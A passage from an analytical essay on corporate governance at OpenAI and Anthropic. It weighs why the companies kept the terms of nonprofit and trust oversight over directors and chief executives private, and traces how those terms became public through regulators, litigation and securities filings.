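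They also gave up the power over directors early, which would be odd if they were trying to protect a bargaining position, unless the states had already made clear that they would accept nothing less. The lawyers mentioned detailed discussions with Bonta's office, so the company may have told the states much more than it told the public.

Bargaining is a plausible reason for OpenAI's silence during those months, but it does not help explain Anthropic's, since no attorney general had to approve the Trust in 2023.

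### Keeping room for unforeseen events

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore helped develop the theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover every future event. People fail to foresee some events and cannot describe others precisely enough for a court to verify. When one of these events happens, the parties have to bargain, and the result depends largely on who has the right to decide if they cannot agree. Economists call this right residual control. Who holds it also affects what people do beforehand. Suppose a nonprofit could spend $10 million on safety staff whose warnings would prevent $16 million of harm. If the nonprofit has the final say, it can act on the warnings, so the staff are worth hiring. If the managers have it, the nonprofit may have to give up half of the benefit to get their cooperation. In that case it would spend $10 million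 to gain $8 million, so it would not hire the staff.

Drafters of an oversight mandate can use the theory to defend leaving the grounds for dismissal open, since nobody in 2023 could have listed every way a chief executive might mishandle a powerful AI model in 2030. But the theory doesn't justify vagueness about who decides. The more events a contract leaves out, the more it matters that everyone knows who has the final decision. For example, a clause stating who can remove directors "at any time, for any reason" leaves the grounds open while making clear who holds the power.

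Hart and Moore later argued that loose terms also have a drawback, because each side comes to feel entitled to the reading that suits it and the losing side tends to cooperate less afterwards. An oversight body that depends on employees' cooperation after a dismissal has a particular reason to avoid this.

Companies may also want to be able to change who decides. KSL reports that Anthropic gives flexibility as its reason for letting the Trust lose its special stock one day. That is a reasonable aim for an untried arrangement, but it requires an amendment procedure, which a company can publish without giving up the flexibility. Publication mainly makes it harder to change the terms unnoticed, which disadvantages the company but helps everyone else.

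### Relying on default law

If a Delaware company's documents don't specify who can dismiss the chief executive, the board has that power by default. A lawyer might therefore mention the power only when the company wants to depart from that default.

In May 2025, Not For Private Gain assumed that default law would apply to OpenAI's plan because the company had published so few details. It concluded that the nonprofit would lose direct control over daily operations and might at most be able to replace the directors. This was close to the final result, so someone who knew Delaware law could have made a good guess, months before October, about who would be able to dismiss the chief executive.

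A reader can rely on the law's default rules only if no private document has overridden them. OpenAI's old operating agreement was one private document that did, and its new bylaws could be another.

OpenAI also promised continuity while changing its legal form. Sam Altman told employees that the nonprofit would go on overseeing and controlling the business, and added, "That will not change." But the business was changing from a limited liability company, where the owners' contract can give one of them direct management, to a corporation, which its board manages by default. Someone who took Altman literally would have expected the nonprofit to keep its direct authority over executives, even though a Delaware lawyer would have expected the new legal form to end it.

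The campaigners also pointed out that, under the default rules, if the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit ahead of the mission, their replacements would have the same duty to balance the two. The new directors might feel obliged to make the same choice, even if they expected the nonprofit to dismiss them for it. The October terms dealt with this problem only for safety and security decisions.

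Default law best explains the missing power over chief executives at both companies. It also fits Anthropic's 2023 statement that the Trust could not remove the company's chief executive. But it cannot explain why Anthropic kept the trust agreement private, because an outsider could not learn from any default rule how many trustees must agree.

### Ordinary confidentiality

Private companies rarely publish their agreements with investors, and trust agreements are normally private too, so Anthropic may have just followed its lawyers' usual practice. OpenAI similarly published excerpts about the mission from its old operating agreement, but not the full list of the nonprofit's powers. A company might also worry that if it published the exact majority needed to override trustees, an opponent would know how many votes to collect.

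The last concern is fairly weak, since the stockholders who could cast those votes probably already knew the number. Companies can also publish such agreements without obvious harm. The Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, publishes the agreement for the Delaware trust behind it, including the June and December 2025 amendments. That agreement is less sensitive than Anthropic's because the trust does not elect the directors of a company worth more than $1 trillion. But many of the terms of Anthropic's agreement that interested outsiders, such as the trustees' voting rules, reveal nothing about the company's customers, prices or models.

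Confidentiality is a good reason to redact part of an agreement, but not to withhold all of it for three years. It probably explains why Anthropic did not publish the agreement in 2023, when few people were asking for it. It is a less convincing explanation after 2024, when critics had identified the particular numbers they wanted and Anthropic could have released only those.

### Gaining credit without the cost

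The least flattering explanation is that a company gets most of the credit for oversight when it announces the arrangement, and faces the drawbacks only if someone uses the power. A vague description is enough to earn the credit, and makes it harder for outsiders to notice that the power is weak. Some critics of the Trust inferred this in 2024.

Technology companies have won goodwill with promises that nobody could enforce. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The motto was not legally binding, and critics later accused Google of abandoning it. Experts told the same outlet that Anthropic's structure also gives the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

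Some evidence counts against the idea that companies hide weak terms to protect their reputations. Anthropic gave the Trust a right to elect most of its board, which is much more power than it needed to give up to improve its reputation. It could instead have set up an advisory board like Axon's, which could not have threatened anyone's job. Anthropic has also now published unflattering terms, such as the override by founders and employees that thezvi found in the prospectus. A company protecting its reputation would want to keep that override private, though securities law left Anthropic little choice once it decided to sell shares to the public.

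Anthropic released the full agreement only when it had to, which fits the critics' inference, but a cautious company with strong terms might have waited just as long. The critics could test their suspicion by comparing the 2023 agreement with the one Anthropic filed. If the early version was easy to override, it is more likely that Anthropic wanted to avoid embarrassment, whereas if it was hard to override, Anthropic gave up three years of good publicity for routine secrecy.

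### How the terms became public

Both companies volunteered summaries of their arrangements, but the more precise information usually came out because of somebody else.

| Date | What became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The nonprofit's planned power to remove OpenAI's directors for any reason | A coalition leader forwarded the lawyers' letter to a journalist |
| October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation's final powers over directors | Two attorneys general set conditions for the restructuring |
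| Spring 2026 | Former directors' reasons for dismissing Altman | Witnesses testified in Musk's lawsuit |
| September 2026 | The Anthropic founders' 50.1% vote | Journalists saw a draft of the prospectus |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's trust and founder agreements | Anthropic filed them for its stock market listing |

The attorneys general had the most influence over the terms because they could demand changes before agreeing to anything. But they published only their own agreements with OpenAI, not the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right.

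The lawsuit revealed a lot about how directors and executives had behaved but less about what the documents allowed, though pleadings can still help to establish that. In April 2025, OpenAI's filing in the case confirmed that the nonprofit "wholly owns and controls" the company that managed the for-profit business. The campaigners then cited this to show how much power the nonprofit stood to lose.

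Outside researchers can get a company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware, and they got Anthropic's long before the listing. This works only for documents that a company has to file. In October 2026, loops read Anthropic's certificate and found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. The override mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which nobody outside could read.

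The most detailed disclosures were those required by securities law. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, which let the regulator review the terms before the public could see them. Reuters saw a copy in September, as The Straits Times reported, and the full filing followed in October. It contained five versions of the company's certificate and bylaws, executive severance contracts, and two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by charities. It also showed that employees lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor.

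Some of these details are directly relevant to a dismissal, though few outsiders would have thought to ask about them. The severance contracts affect what a dismissal would cost, and the charities' shares give Amodei more votes than his own shares alone would.

OpenAI has not yet had to make a filing of this kind. If it lists its shares, it may well have to file the safety committee's contract as a material agreement. It could then ask to black out parts of the contract, but it would have to argue that those parts do not matter to investors.
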